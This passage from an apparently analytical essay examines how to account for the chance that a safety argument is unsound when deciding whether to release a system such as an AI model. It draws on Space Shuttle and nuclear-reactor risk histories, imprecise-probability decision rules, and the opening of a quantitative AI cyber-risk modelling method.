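A reviewer who has no estimate of P(X | not A) can let it range from 0 to 1. If the developer's argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, the total risk then lies between 0.000095 and 0.050095. The expected loss from release is between 0.095 and about 50 units, so the developer can't tell from this interval whether to accept a loss of 1 unit from delay. If delay would instead mean a loss of 100 units, the risk threshold is 0.1, which is above the whole interval, so the developer should release even if an unsound argument would mean certain catastrophe.

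Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, derived the same upper limit for software that protects machinery such as reactors. Suppose an expert is confident to degree 1 − x that the probability of failure on demand, meaning each time the plant calls on the software, is no more than y. The expert will say nothing else. The most pessimistic distribution that fits this statement puts a probability of 1 − x on exactly y, and a probability of x on certain failure. Its average is

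y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0001, this is 0.050095, the top of the developer's interval. The formula treats x and y alike, so an expert with 5% doubt cannot use it to claim a failure probability below 5%, however small y is. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert who believes the probability is 0.0001 must be 99.91% confident of that to claim 0.001. The developer's threshold is also 0.001 and its figure is 0.0001, so it would need the same confidence to justify release on a worst-case basis.

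Their interest in the problem came partly from Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Its protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, but a wider review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware system whose reliability was easier to defend. At one stage people seemed to reason that, since they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. On a worst-case basis, that reasoning would require 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure. Later tests under representative conditions supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

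Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful before a system has run, but it falls quickly once the system runs without failing, because one success rules out software that was certain to fail. If the expert starts with 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.0005, the bound drops from 0.0105 to 0.0030 after one success and to 0.00057 after 50. It never falls below 0.0005 unless the expert assigns some probability to the software having no faults.

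For a developer with 95% confidence in 0.0001, the same method brings the bound below 0.001 after 21 years without a catastrophe. Reaching 95% confidence in 0.001 from outcomes alone would take about 3,000 such years. The method takes fewer because it starts with the 95% confidence supplied by the developer's argument. But the 21 years must again come from similar systems, and a developer considering its first release has no such years to count.

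### Objections to the correction

One complaint is that the method replaces a calculated number with two guesses. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know the two new probabilities accurately, but argue that crude values are enough to change how we see a very low estimate. This is convincing for an estimate of one in a billion, where almost any plausible guesses give a much higher total. It is less convincing for the developer, because a reviewer could hardly tell a P(X | not A) of 0.01 from one of 0.05, and the decision depends on which it is. The formula still gives the developer a target, which is to show that the risk would stay below about 0.018 even if its main argument failed. A limit on the number of users, or a reliable way to withdraw the system, might help show this.

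Mangano objected at the Oxford conference that he could apply a 1 in 1,000 chance to everything. According to Reason, Ord replied that his analysis applied only to experiments that put human survival at risk. The paper gives a better answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Comparing the risks of both options also guards against a hasty decision to delay. If a hidden flaw in the developer's belief that delay is safe gives delay a risk of 0.002, then release, at 0.0026, adds only 0.0006 and is the better choice.

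*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on public debate about AI and other risks, discusses a related worry called Pascal's mugging. If even tiny probabilities count, anyone could block almost anything by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection only if those claims are at least somewhat credible.

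The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake too. They suppose a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value after all. The one-in-a-billion estimate then becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. So doubts about the method weaken the correction without cancelling it. They can, however, change the developer's decision. A board that gives equal weight to 0.0001 and the corrected 0.0026 arrives at 0.00135 and should wait. A board that gives the correction only 10% weight arrives at 0.00035 and should release.

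### Why very low figures go up

It may seem that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

P(X) = P(X | A) + P(not A) × (P(X | not A) − P(X | A)).

The total is higher than the report's figure if an unsound argument makes the catastrophe more likely than that figure, and lower if it makes it less likely. Ord and colleagues point out that practically any value of P(X | not A) will be higher than an extremely low figure. The next table uses a 5% chance of unsoundness and a P(X | not A) of 0.01 throughout.

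| Report's figure | Corrected figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 0.0005 | 500,000 times higher |
| 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 6 times higher |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.0955 | 4.5% lower |

If there is a 5% chance that the safety argument is unsound, correcting for it can raise the developer's figure about 500-fold, but can never lower a figure by more than 5%. An insurer pricing a harm that happens to one customer in ten can mostly ignore this kind of doubt because the harm is already common.

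The asymmetry makes it hard to reward safer designs. Suppose a developer improves its safeguards so much that its calculated risk falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001. With P(X | not A) at 0.01, the corrected figure falls only from about 0.0006 to 0.0005. The improvement could be real and large, but the reviewer sees little change because almost all of the remaining figure comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Past this point, the developer would do better to make the argument more reliable or to reduce the harm that would follow if it failed.

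### A second argument

Adding an independent argument for the same conclusion can make a safety case more reliable. The LHC physicists did this for black holes. They first argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not decay, they should keep their electric charge. Matter would then have stopped the charged black holes made by cosmic rays, so the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety. If black holes did not keep their charge, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues think the combination is much stronger than any one of these arguments.

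A multi-legged argument supports a safety claim with two or more lines of reasoning, called legs. In 1996 a British defence standard recommended using two diverse legs to increase confidence in a safety claim, but according to Bishop and colleagues it gave no guidance on how much confidence the second leg adds.

The developer can make a rough calculation. Its second argument might be that the system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe even with every safeguard switched off. Suppose this argument also has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that either argument, if sound, would keep the risk at 0.0001. If their failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If the risk would then be 0.05, the total is

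0.0001 × 0.9975 + 0.05 × 0.0025 = 0.000225,

so the developer should release. With the first argument alone, the total was 0.0026.

A second argument helps less if it shares assumptions with the first, just as 30 climate models help less if their errors are correlated. Both of the developer's arguments might rely on tests that miss what the system can do. If the second argument fails in half of the cases where the first one does, the chance that both fail is 0.025 and the total rises to about 0.00135, so delay is again the better choice. Delay becomes the better choice once the second argument fails in a little over a third of those cases.

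Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and splitting the assessment between one team that tries to judge the risk objectively and another that tries to show the danger is real. They warn that analysts who want a particular answer tend to find it. Two arguments by the same people, who all want to release the system, could therefore fail together even if the arguments share no technical assumptions.

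### The Space Shuttle

The 5% in these calculations is invented. Engineering history gives some idea of how far real risk models have fallen short, but not a rate that a developer could simply adopt.

NASA lost two Space Shuttles and their crews in 135 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) collects analysts' estimates of the chance of such a loss on each flight.

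| When made | Estimated chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|
| 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, using more past data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995, partial risk model | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, similar model | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010, full risk models | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| First flight, reassessed with hindsight | 1 in 12 |

If the true chance of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 1,000 on every flight, the probability of losing two or more in 135 flights would have been about 0.8%. At 1 in 10,000, it would have been about 0.009%. The accidents are therefore strong evidence against the lowest estimates. The 1983 estimate was too high for the whole programme but much closer for its early flights.

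The last row comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study that used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues then removed from this model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. Just before the 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger disaster, the risk calculated with hindsight was about five times what a detailed model would have shown at the time. The factor of five also comes from a risk model, and the people who made it knew which parts had failed. But the high early risk of 1 in 12 per flight is at least compatible with the record, since at that risk the first 24 flights would all have succeeded about 12% of the time.

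NASA's engineers knew in advance that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated how likely these problems were to destroy the vehicle, partly because so many flights had gone well. Adding more pathways to a model does not help if analysts give them probabilities that are much too low. NASA's Shuttle manager John Shannon told an interviewer, in remarks reproduced by collectSPACE, that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. This seems too generous, given the 1983 estimate.

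The Shuttle's history also gives little reason to do without risk models. The most optimistic estimate came from engineering judgement, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident.

The shortfall varies widely among other rockets. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were built in a great hurry, was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. For the Delta, which engineers developed from an earlier rocket after replacing its weak parts, the two risks were almost the same.

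### Nuclear reactors

Core damage is a reactor accident in which the fuel overheats and may melt. Reactor designers often arrive at very low estimates of its frequency by multiplying the probabilities that several safety systems fail. In 1966, for example, General Electric multiplied the failure rates of three subsystems, each expected to fail once in a hundred years, to estimate a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure. The developer's three-step calculation has the same form.

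*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) shows how assuming that failures are independent can go wrong. The Fukushima plant had 13 backup generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

Raju then compares such figures with the accident record. He counts eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. Manufacturers of three newer designs gave figures between 1 and 7 per 10 million reactor-years. At 1 per 10 million, one would expect 0.0015 accidents over the whole record. Raju calculates that the probability of the true rate being that low is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, if all accident rates are treated as equally likely at the start. He says the exact number depends on his simplified model, which treats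 accidents as independent. That assumption clearly matters, since one tsunami caused three of the eight. Counting Fukushima as a single accident leaves six, and he reports that his conclusion holds with that count and even if safety is assumed to improve exponentially over time.

Staff at the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, reject this kind of comparison as a basis for regulation. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats reactors as interchangeable, when designs, sites and operating practices differ and operators have made many improvements after accidents. Risk models for American plants give core-damage frequencies from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of about 5 in 100,000. The American record contains one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The NRC staff calculate that this is compatible with a frequency anywhere from about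 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000 per year, so it cannot show that the current models are wrong. They still accept that a large gap between models and accident statistics can be a useful reason to re-examine the models.

The regulator's objection is a good reason not to use old reactors to estimate the risk of a particular new one, but it is weaker as a defence of risk models in general. If engineers improved a plant after an accident revealed something the model had missed, the improvement is evidence that the earlier estimate was too low. A fairer test compares an old estimate with what happened to the kind of reactor it described.

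The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, comes closest to allowing a risk estimate to be checked against experience. It put the frequency of a core melt at an American commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. A 1981 paper also titled *WASH-1400* compared the study with experience and concluded that this figure could not be an underestimate. Benjamin and colleagues compare the figure with the worldwide accident record up to 2012. They count three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, treating Fukushima as a single accident, and find a rate about four times the study's figure. Over the first 4,000 reactor-years alone, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the rate is ten times the study's figure.

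They also classify the three accidents by cause. Only Fukushima arose from a known kind of risk. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked adequate instruments, and at Chernobyl they made errors that risk models of the time did not cover. The rate from known risks alone was therefore about 1 in 15,000, close to the study's estimate. One accident is very little evidence, and excluding the accidents that a model missed is bound to make it look better. Still, the classification suggests that a model can be fairly accurate about the risks it includes while its estimate of the total risk is several times too low.

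These histories would lead the developer to different decisions. If its model underestimates the risk by a factor of three to five, the true risk is 0.0003 to 0.0005 and it should release. At a factor of ten, release and delay are equally good. If the factor is at least 700, as Raju's comparison suggests for the newer reactor designs, the risk is 0.07 or more and delay is clearly better. None of these cases was chosen at random, because analysts tend to re-examine risk models after an accident. But most estimates of very rare harms are never tested, so the record may also leave out many failures.

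Benjamin and colleagues recommend requiring a margin between the calculated risk and the highest tolerable risk. The size of the margin would depend on how new and complex the system is and how much schedule pressure its builders face. A tenfold margin would suit a system like the early Soviet rockets, and the developer's estimate of 0.0001 would only just meet it.

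## Deciding without a single probability distribution

A safety margin multiplies one risk figure by a factor that somebody has to choose. The alternative is to use an imprecise probability, which is a set or interval of all the probabilities that the evidence allows. The developer already has one, the interval from 0.000095 to 0.050095 that follows from a 5% chance that its argument is unsound.

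The expected loss from release then ranges from 0.095 to 50.095 units, compared with 1 for delay, so the cost-loss rule does not determine which to choose and the developer needs another rule.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. The highest expected loss is 50.095 units for release and 1 for delay, so under this rule the developer should delay. Economists call this rule maximin because they usually work with gains and pick the option whose smallest gain is largest.

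An option's regret is how much more it loses than the best option the developer could have chosen, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the true risk is 0.050095, delay is best and release loses 49.095 units more. If the true risk is 0.000095, release is best and delay loses 0.905 units more. Delay has the smaller maximum regret, so the developer should again delay.

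A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such options E-admissible. Release is best if the risk is 0.0001 and delay is best if it is 0.01, so the developer may do either.

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. They disagree here if the developer loses 40 units by delaying. Maximin still favours delay, because 40 is less than the worst-case loss from release, 50.095. Minimax regret favours release, because release could be at most 10.095 units worse than delay, while delay could be 39.905 units worse than release.

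| Cost of delay | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret | Best under some probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delay | Delay | Either |
| 40 | Delay | Release | Either |
| 100 | Release | Release | Release |

Under minimax regret, the developer releases when the loss from delay exceeds 25.095 units, the midpoint of the range of expected losses. With two options, one of which has a known loss, the rule always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the interval. The developer would therefore act as though an unsound argument meant a 50% chance of catastrophe. The rule is less neutral than it looks, because few reviewers would give that as their own estimate.

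### Partial identification

The developer's interval is an example of what econometricians call partial identification, in which the data and credible assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to a point. Manski introduces the idea with missing data. Suppose 80% of the people surveyed answer a question, and half of those say yes. If nobody knows anything about the rest, the share of the whole group that would say yes lies between 40% and 60%. The range is as wide as the share of missing answers, so a larger survey will not narrow it if one person in five still refuses to answer.

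In the developer's case, the 5% chance that the argument is unsound corresponds to the missing answers, so the interval is 0.05 wide however many times the analysts run their risk model. They can narrow it only by improving the argument or learning something about what would happen if the argument failed.

Further assumptions also narrow a range, but Manski proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In one of his examples, the data put the survival rates of three doctors' patients at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. The first range is the narrowest but doesn't affect the result. Similarly, a crude second argument that put the developer's risk below 0.0008 would be enough for release under every rule, even if it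 didn't show how far below, but the board would have to trust the assumptions behind that limit.

Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied this approach to climate policy in 2021. Researchers usually combine the results of many climate models into one projection. Manski points out that averaging appears to succeed partly because of algebra. If one model is 1 degree too warm and another is 3 degrees too warm, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average of the two projections is 2 degrees too warm, so its squared error is 4, which is lower than the models' average squared error but higher than the better model's.

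Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and compared policies by minimax regret. They used an economic model to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. A policy chosen this way depends on which climate models are in the set, but not on any weights assigned to them. Manski acknowledges that decision theory assumes a complete list of possible states of the world and does not deal with states nobody has thought of. If every climate model omits the same process, the minimax regret comparison omits it too.

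Minimax regret can also recommend splitting a decision. When a health planner can give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest, Manski shows that the rule divides them so as to balance the two possible mistakes. His formula would have the developer release the system to 1.8% of its users:

0.905 / (0.905 + 49.095) = 0.0181.

The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for a treatment that affects only the patient who receives it, but it may be badly wrong for an AI system, because a single attacker among the 1.8% might cause the catastrophe. A small release could still be worthwhile for what the developer would learn from it, but the formula does not count that benefit.

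### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends describing AI risk with two numbers from Dempster–Shafer theory (Shafer, 1976), called belief and plausibility. Lohn thinks these numbers suit AI risk because most of the uncertainty about it comes from ignorance rather than randomness.

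He illustrates belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief measures the evidence for an event, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the evidence against the event. Two sides are known to be blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. A person who assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones would give a probability of 1/3.

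Lohn writes an assessment as a triplet of certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. An analyst who doubts an expert can multiply the expert's two certainties by a reliability and assign the rest to ignorance. For example, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a colonel of murder, the jury should have a belief of 0.8 that he is guilty. It should assign the other 0.2 to ignorance rather than innocence, since an unreliable witness's accusation is not evidence either way.

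Taken at face value, the developer's risk model gives the triplet [0.0001, 0.9999, 0]. If the argument is 95% reliable, this becomes

[0.000095, 0.949905, 0.05].

The belief in a catastrophe is 0.000095 and its plausibility is 0.050095, the two ends of the developer's interval. The board can see from the triplet that almost all of the plausibility comes from ignorance rather than evidence that a catastrophe will happen.

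This separation might help explain why experts disagree. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. He shows that both groups could have the same belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics had the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group had [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, and he thinks their arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the risk and how strong it is against.

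The method is less helpful when somebody needs a single number from the triplet. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which removes the doubt about the argument. For the developer this gives 0.000095/0.95 = 0.0001, the original figure, and so favours release. The pignistic transformation instead splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives 0.025095 and favours delay. The board still has to judge what the 5% means for the decision.

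Combining experts' estimates also requires care. Suppose two people each know that a fair die has a 1/6 chance of showing a six. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine assessments, multiplies their certainties and rescales the results, giving a chance of 1/26. The rule treats the two statements as separate pieces of evidence against a six, when both describe the same chance. For experts who interpret the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which leaves the answer at 1/6. For independent experts who conflict, he also describes Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of none, and another is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of none, the combined plausibility of catastrophe is 0.042 under Dempster's rule and 0.32 under Yager's.

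Lohn acknowledges that these rules can give strange and varied results, and that after combining conflicting evidence people can't always read belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability. His main aim is to describe and communicate risk better. Even with a good triplet, the developer has to choose between rules like the worst case and minimax regret.

### Possibility theory

Katzav and colleagues would rather give no probability distribution for future climate than an unreliable one. They think sets of distributions are an improvement on a single one, but they prefer possibility theory, which gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). At least one outcome must have a degree of 1. The possibility of a group of outcomes is the highest degree of any member, so possibilities do not add up as probabilities do. If two events are both fully possible,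 the possibility that one or the other happens is still 1.

Each event also has a necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility that it does not happen. In *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, Lawson (2024) treats possibility as an upper limit on probability. He argues that this is most useful to cautious people who need early warning of a harmful event, because forecasters can often tell that an event is possible before they can say how probable it is.

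Katzav and colleagues prefer possibilities for a related reason. Scientists disagree about how seriously to take the extreme sea level rise from Antarctica that simple models suggest. Giving such a rise a range of low probabilities would rule out the chance that it could turn out to be as serious a prospect as the outcomes scientists already accept. A degree of possibility below 1 means only that it is unclear whether to take the outcome seriously.

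Le Cozannet and colleagues applied possibility theory to sea-level rise in 2017. The IPCC had given a probability of at least 66% that the sea would rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 under high emissions. The researchers treated every rise in that range as fully possible and gave lower degrees of possibility to values outside it, out to the most extreme published estimates. They still used the climate models, but they did not treat agreement between models as a measure of likelihood. A qualitative version of the theory only ranks possibilities, so a forecaster could prefer one study to another without saying by how much.

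Possibility theory also has substantial drawbacks. With only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, at least one must have a possibility of 1. If that is "no catastrophe", the necessity of catastrophe is 0, so the developer's interval becomes 0 to 0.050095 and loses its lower limit of 0.000095. This loss hardly matters here, but the way possibilities combine does. The possibility that at least one of several events occurs is the largest of their individual possibilities, not the sum. Suppose ten separate pathways each have a probability of at most 0.0002. The total could be as high as 0.002, which is above the developer's threshold of 0.001. If analysts treat these limits as possibilities, the combined possibility is still 0.0002.

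The theory also makes trade-offs difficult. A board told that a catastrophe is fully possible knows it should take the danger seriously, but not how much avoiding it is worth.

Until recently it was also unclear how to check such forecasts against outcomes. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes a scorecard of five numbers and illustrates it with American forecasts of severe storms. Lawson drops the requirement that some outcome have a possibility of 1, and treats the gap between 1 and the highest possibility as the forecaster's ignorance. In one example, the six categories of storm risk, from none to high, have possibilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, so the ignorance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

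Suppose the fourth category, "enhanced", then occurs. The method divides every degree by the highest, 0.6, to separate the shape of the forecast from its ignorance. The scorecard would be as follows.

| Measure | What it describes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of truth | Rescaled possibility of what happened | 1 |
| Diffuseness | Average rescaled possibility of all categories | 0.375 |
| Support margin | Depth of truth minus diffuseness | 0.625 |
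| Ignorance | Gap between the highest original degree and 1 | 0.4 |
| Conditional necessity | Lead of what happened over its nearest rival | 0.33 |

Lawson also converts the forecast into probabilities, setting aside 0.4 for "unsure". This gives the enhanced category a probability of 0.267. Rescaling the original numbers to sum to 1 would give it 0.444 and hide the ignorance.

Lawson has so far tried the scorecard only on synthetic data. He also leaves open whether it is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really think. The developer would still need outcomes to score forecasts against, but only about six of Lawson's 800 synthetic days fall in the highest category, and a catastrophe would be far rarer.

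### Paying a penalty for leaving the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a way to keep using a model while allowing for the chance that it is wrong. The decision maker imagines an opponent who may replace the model's probabilities with worse ones but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The alternatives that most affect the decision are therefore those that are harmful and still close to the model.

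For the developer, let p be the model's probability of catastrophe, r an alternative and L the loss. The adjusted loss from release is the largest value, over all r, of

rL − λ × [r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The expression in square brackets is relative entropy, the measure that Frigg and colleagues used to compare the two forecasts of the pond. The number λ sets the price of moving away from the model, so a high value means that the developer trusts the model. The largest value works out at

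λ ln(1 − p + p e^(L/λ)).

The table uses the developer's probability of 0.0001 and loss of 1,000.

| Penalty λ | Alternative that counts most | Adjusted loss from release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 116 |
| 200 | 0.015 | 2.9 |
| 276 | 0.0037 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00027 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

The loss from delay is 1 unit, so the developer should delay at a penalty of 200 and release at 1,000. The choice depends on how much the developer trusts the model. Since λ has no obvious meaning to a board, the middle column may be a better guide to choosing it. At a penalty of 200, the developer plans mainly for a risk about 150 times the model's figure, while at 1,000 it plans mainly for one less than three times the figure. The past accuracy of similar risk models could help the board decide which penalty is more reasonable.

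*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) extends this criterion to several models and derives it from axioms about rational preference. It distinguishes uncertainty about which model is right from fear that all of them are wrong. The decision maker calculates the adjusted loss for each model and uses the highest. Suppose the developer adds the version of its model in which attackers get four tries, with a risk of 0.00039. At a penalty of 1,000, the adjusted loss rises from 0.17 to 0.67, and release is still better. Adding the version in which attackers also learn from failure, with a risk of 0.00143, raises the loss to 2.5 and makes delay better. If the penalty is unlimited, the criterion becomes the ordinary worst-case rule applied to the listed models.

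This criterion rewards improvements to the system, unlike the correction for an unsound argument. If better safeguards cut the model's risk estimate from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the adjusted loss at a penalty of 200 falls from 2.9 to 0.03.

The same feature makes it weak against missing pathways. If a model gives catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, the relative entropy of any other probability is infinite, so the adjusted loss is zero at every penalty. A figure of one in a billion would give an adjusted loss of only 0.00003 at a penalty of 200. A model can produce a figure that low because it leaves out the main danger. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow other measures of distance, but using one that admits dangers the model excludes requires some view of how likely those dangers are.

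### Sets ranked by confidence

Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg (2021), in *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles*, adapt an existing method, the confidence approach, and apply it to insurance prices that depend on hurricane models. The decision maker starts with a small set of probabilities and adds larger sets that contain it. Because a larger set is less precise, people can be more confident that it includes the truth. The stakes determine how much confidence the decision requires. The decision maker then takes the smallest set that provides it and applies a rule, such as judging each option by its worst case.

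The developer's sets might look like this.

| Confidence | Yearly risk | Highest expected loss from release | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0001 | 0.1 | Release |
| Medium | 0.0001 to 0.0008 | 0.8 | Release |
| High | 0.000095 to 0.050095 | 50.095 | Delay |

A company choosing between two office printers can reasonably act on its best estimate, but a developer risking an irreversible catastrophe would presumably need high confidence, and so should delay. The approach explains why the same evidence can be good enough for one decision but not for another, even under the same decision rule.

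In this method, the stakes affect the decision through both the size of the loss and the choice of the set of probability distributions, whereas in expected-utility theory they count only through the loss. This difference seems defensible, since people want better evidence before they take bigger risks. But someone has to decide how much confidence a given loss requires, and a developer that wants to release could argue that medium confidence is enough. A regulator can prevent this by setting the required level before the analysts produce any figures.

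### Indecision and arbitrary limits

The permissive rule does not help the board choose between release and delay. It may also allow a foolish series of choices. For example, the board could delay for a year, learn nothing, and then release the system on the same evidence. The rule permits each step, but the total loss is 1 unit greater than if the board had released at once, whatever the true risk. The board can avoid this by comparing whole plans and rejecting any that does worse than another under every probability in the set.

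Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues start from a similar problem, which is that often no option is best under every model. Their criterion is one cautious way to choose in those cases. Manski accepts that a choice made by such a rule is at most reasonable, not optimal. A developer could claim that its choice is optimal by picking one model and ignoring the rest, but Manski considers such claims fragile.

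The complaint that the limits of the set are arbitrary is harder to answer. Katzav and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Hall and colleagues that drew an envelope around the published distributions for climate sensitivity. The envelope shows how far the studies disagree, but not whether they cover everything that is compatible with current knowledge. The developer's interval has a similar weakness, because it depends on a precise 5% chance that the argument is unsound. If that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the risk lies between 0.00008 and 0.20008, and the expected loss from release could be as high as 200 units. A developer who would lose 100 units by delaying, and who could release under every rule before, should now delay under the worst-case rule.

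Choosing a single probability is at least as arbitrary as choosing a set of them, since a single probability is a set with one member. An interval's limits are also easier to challenge than a single number, because a critic only has to produce a credible value outside them. An interval therefore needs the same kind of defence as a point estimate, and the developer should not treat it as safe merely because it is wide.

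### Excessive caution

The worst-case rule uses only the upper end of the set, so it gives even less credit for a safer design than the correction for an unsound argument does. Cutting the developer's calculated risk by a factor of 100 lowers the highest expected loss from release only from 50.095 to 50.001 units.

The worst-case rule's choice can also depend on which option people have examined. The example so far assumes that delay removes the whole risk. Suppose the argument for that assumption also has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is unknown. The highest expected loss from delay is then 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 51 units, and the rule switches to release.

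The developer can be less cautious by giving some weight to the best case. If it gives weight w to the upper end of its range of losses and the rest to the lower end, release has a weighted loss of 0.095 + 50w units and is the better choice if w is below 0.018. This is the same calculation as assuming a probability of w for catastrophe when the argument is unsound, so choosing the weight in effect means choosing a single probability.

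### Whether every choice reveals a probability

The developer must release or delay, but that one choice reveals very little about what it thinks the risk is. If the developer minimizes expected loss, release shows only that it puts the risk at or below 0.001. Under the worst-case rule, delay shows only that it can't exclude a risk above 0.001. Having to choose therefore does not support some people's conclusion that imprecise probabilities are an illusion.

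The stronger version of the claim relies on a theorem that L. J. Savage published in 1954. If a person's choices across all possible options satisfy certain axioms, they choose as if maximizing expected utility with a single probability distribution. Manski points out that this distribution is a mathematical construct that follows from the choices. It need not be related to the real risk or to how the person thinks about it.

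People who use the worst-case rule violate the axioms. With the developer's interval, someone who stood to lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe would pay up to 50.095 units to remove that danger, which implies a probability of 0.050095. Someone with nothing at stake would pay at most 0.095 units for a ticket that returned 1,000 units if the catastrophe happened, which implies a probability of 0.000095. Both prices follow from the same interval, but no single probability explains both.

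A defender of Savage's axioms can reply that such choices are irrational. That is a claim about how people ought to choose, and it needs its own argument, since the choices themselves do not reveal a single probability. Only a narrower part of the objection is useful to the developer's board. If the board releases the system because it expects a loss of less than 1 unit, it is committed to putting the risk, if the argument is unsound, below about 0.018. The board can state and defend that limit in the safety case without giving a distribution for anything else.

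## How AI risk figures are built and what their models leave out

The developer's three-step model is much simpler than the risk models that analysts now build for AI. In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a general method for building them in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method calculates risk by multiplying how often somebody starts a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain happens, and the harm that follows.

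The method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into parameters, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and estimate how much a given score would raise each parameter. Finally, they combine the estimates into a distribution for the total harm. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

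### A ransomware gang without AI

In the scenario the companion paper sets out in full, a gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a vulnerable web application. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the copies private, which criminals call double extortion.

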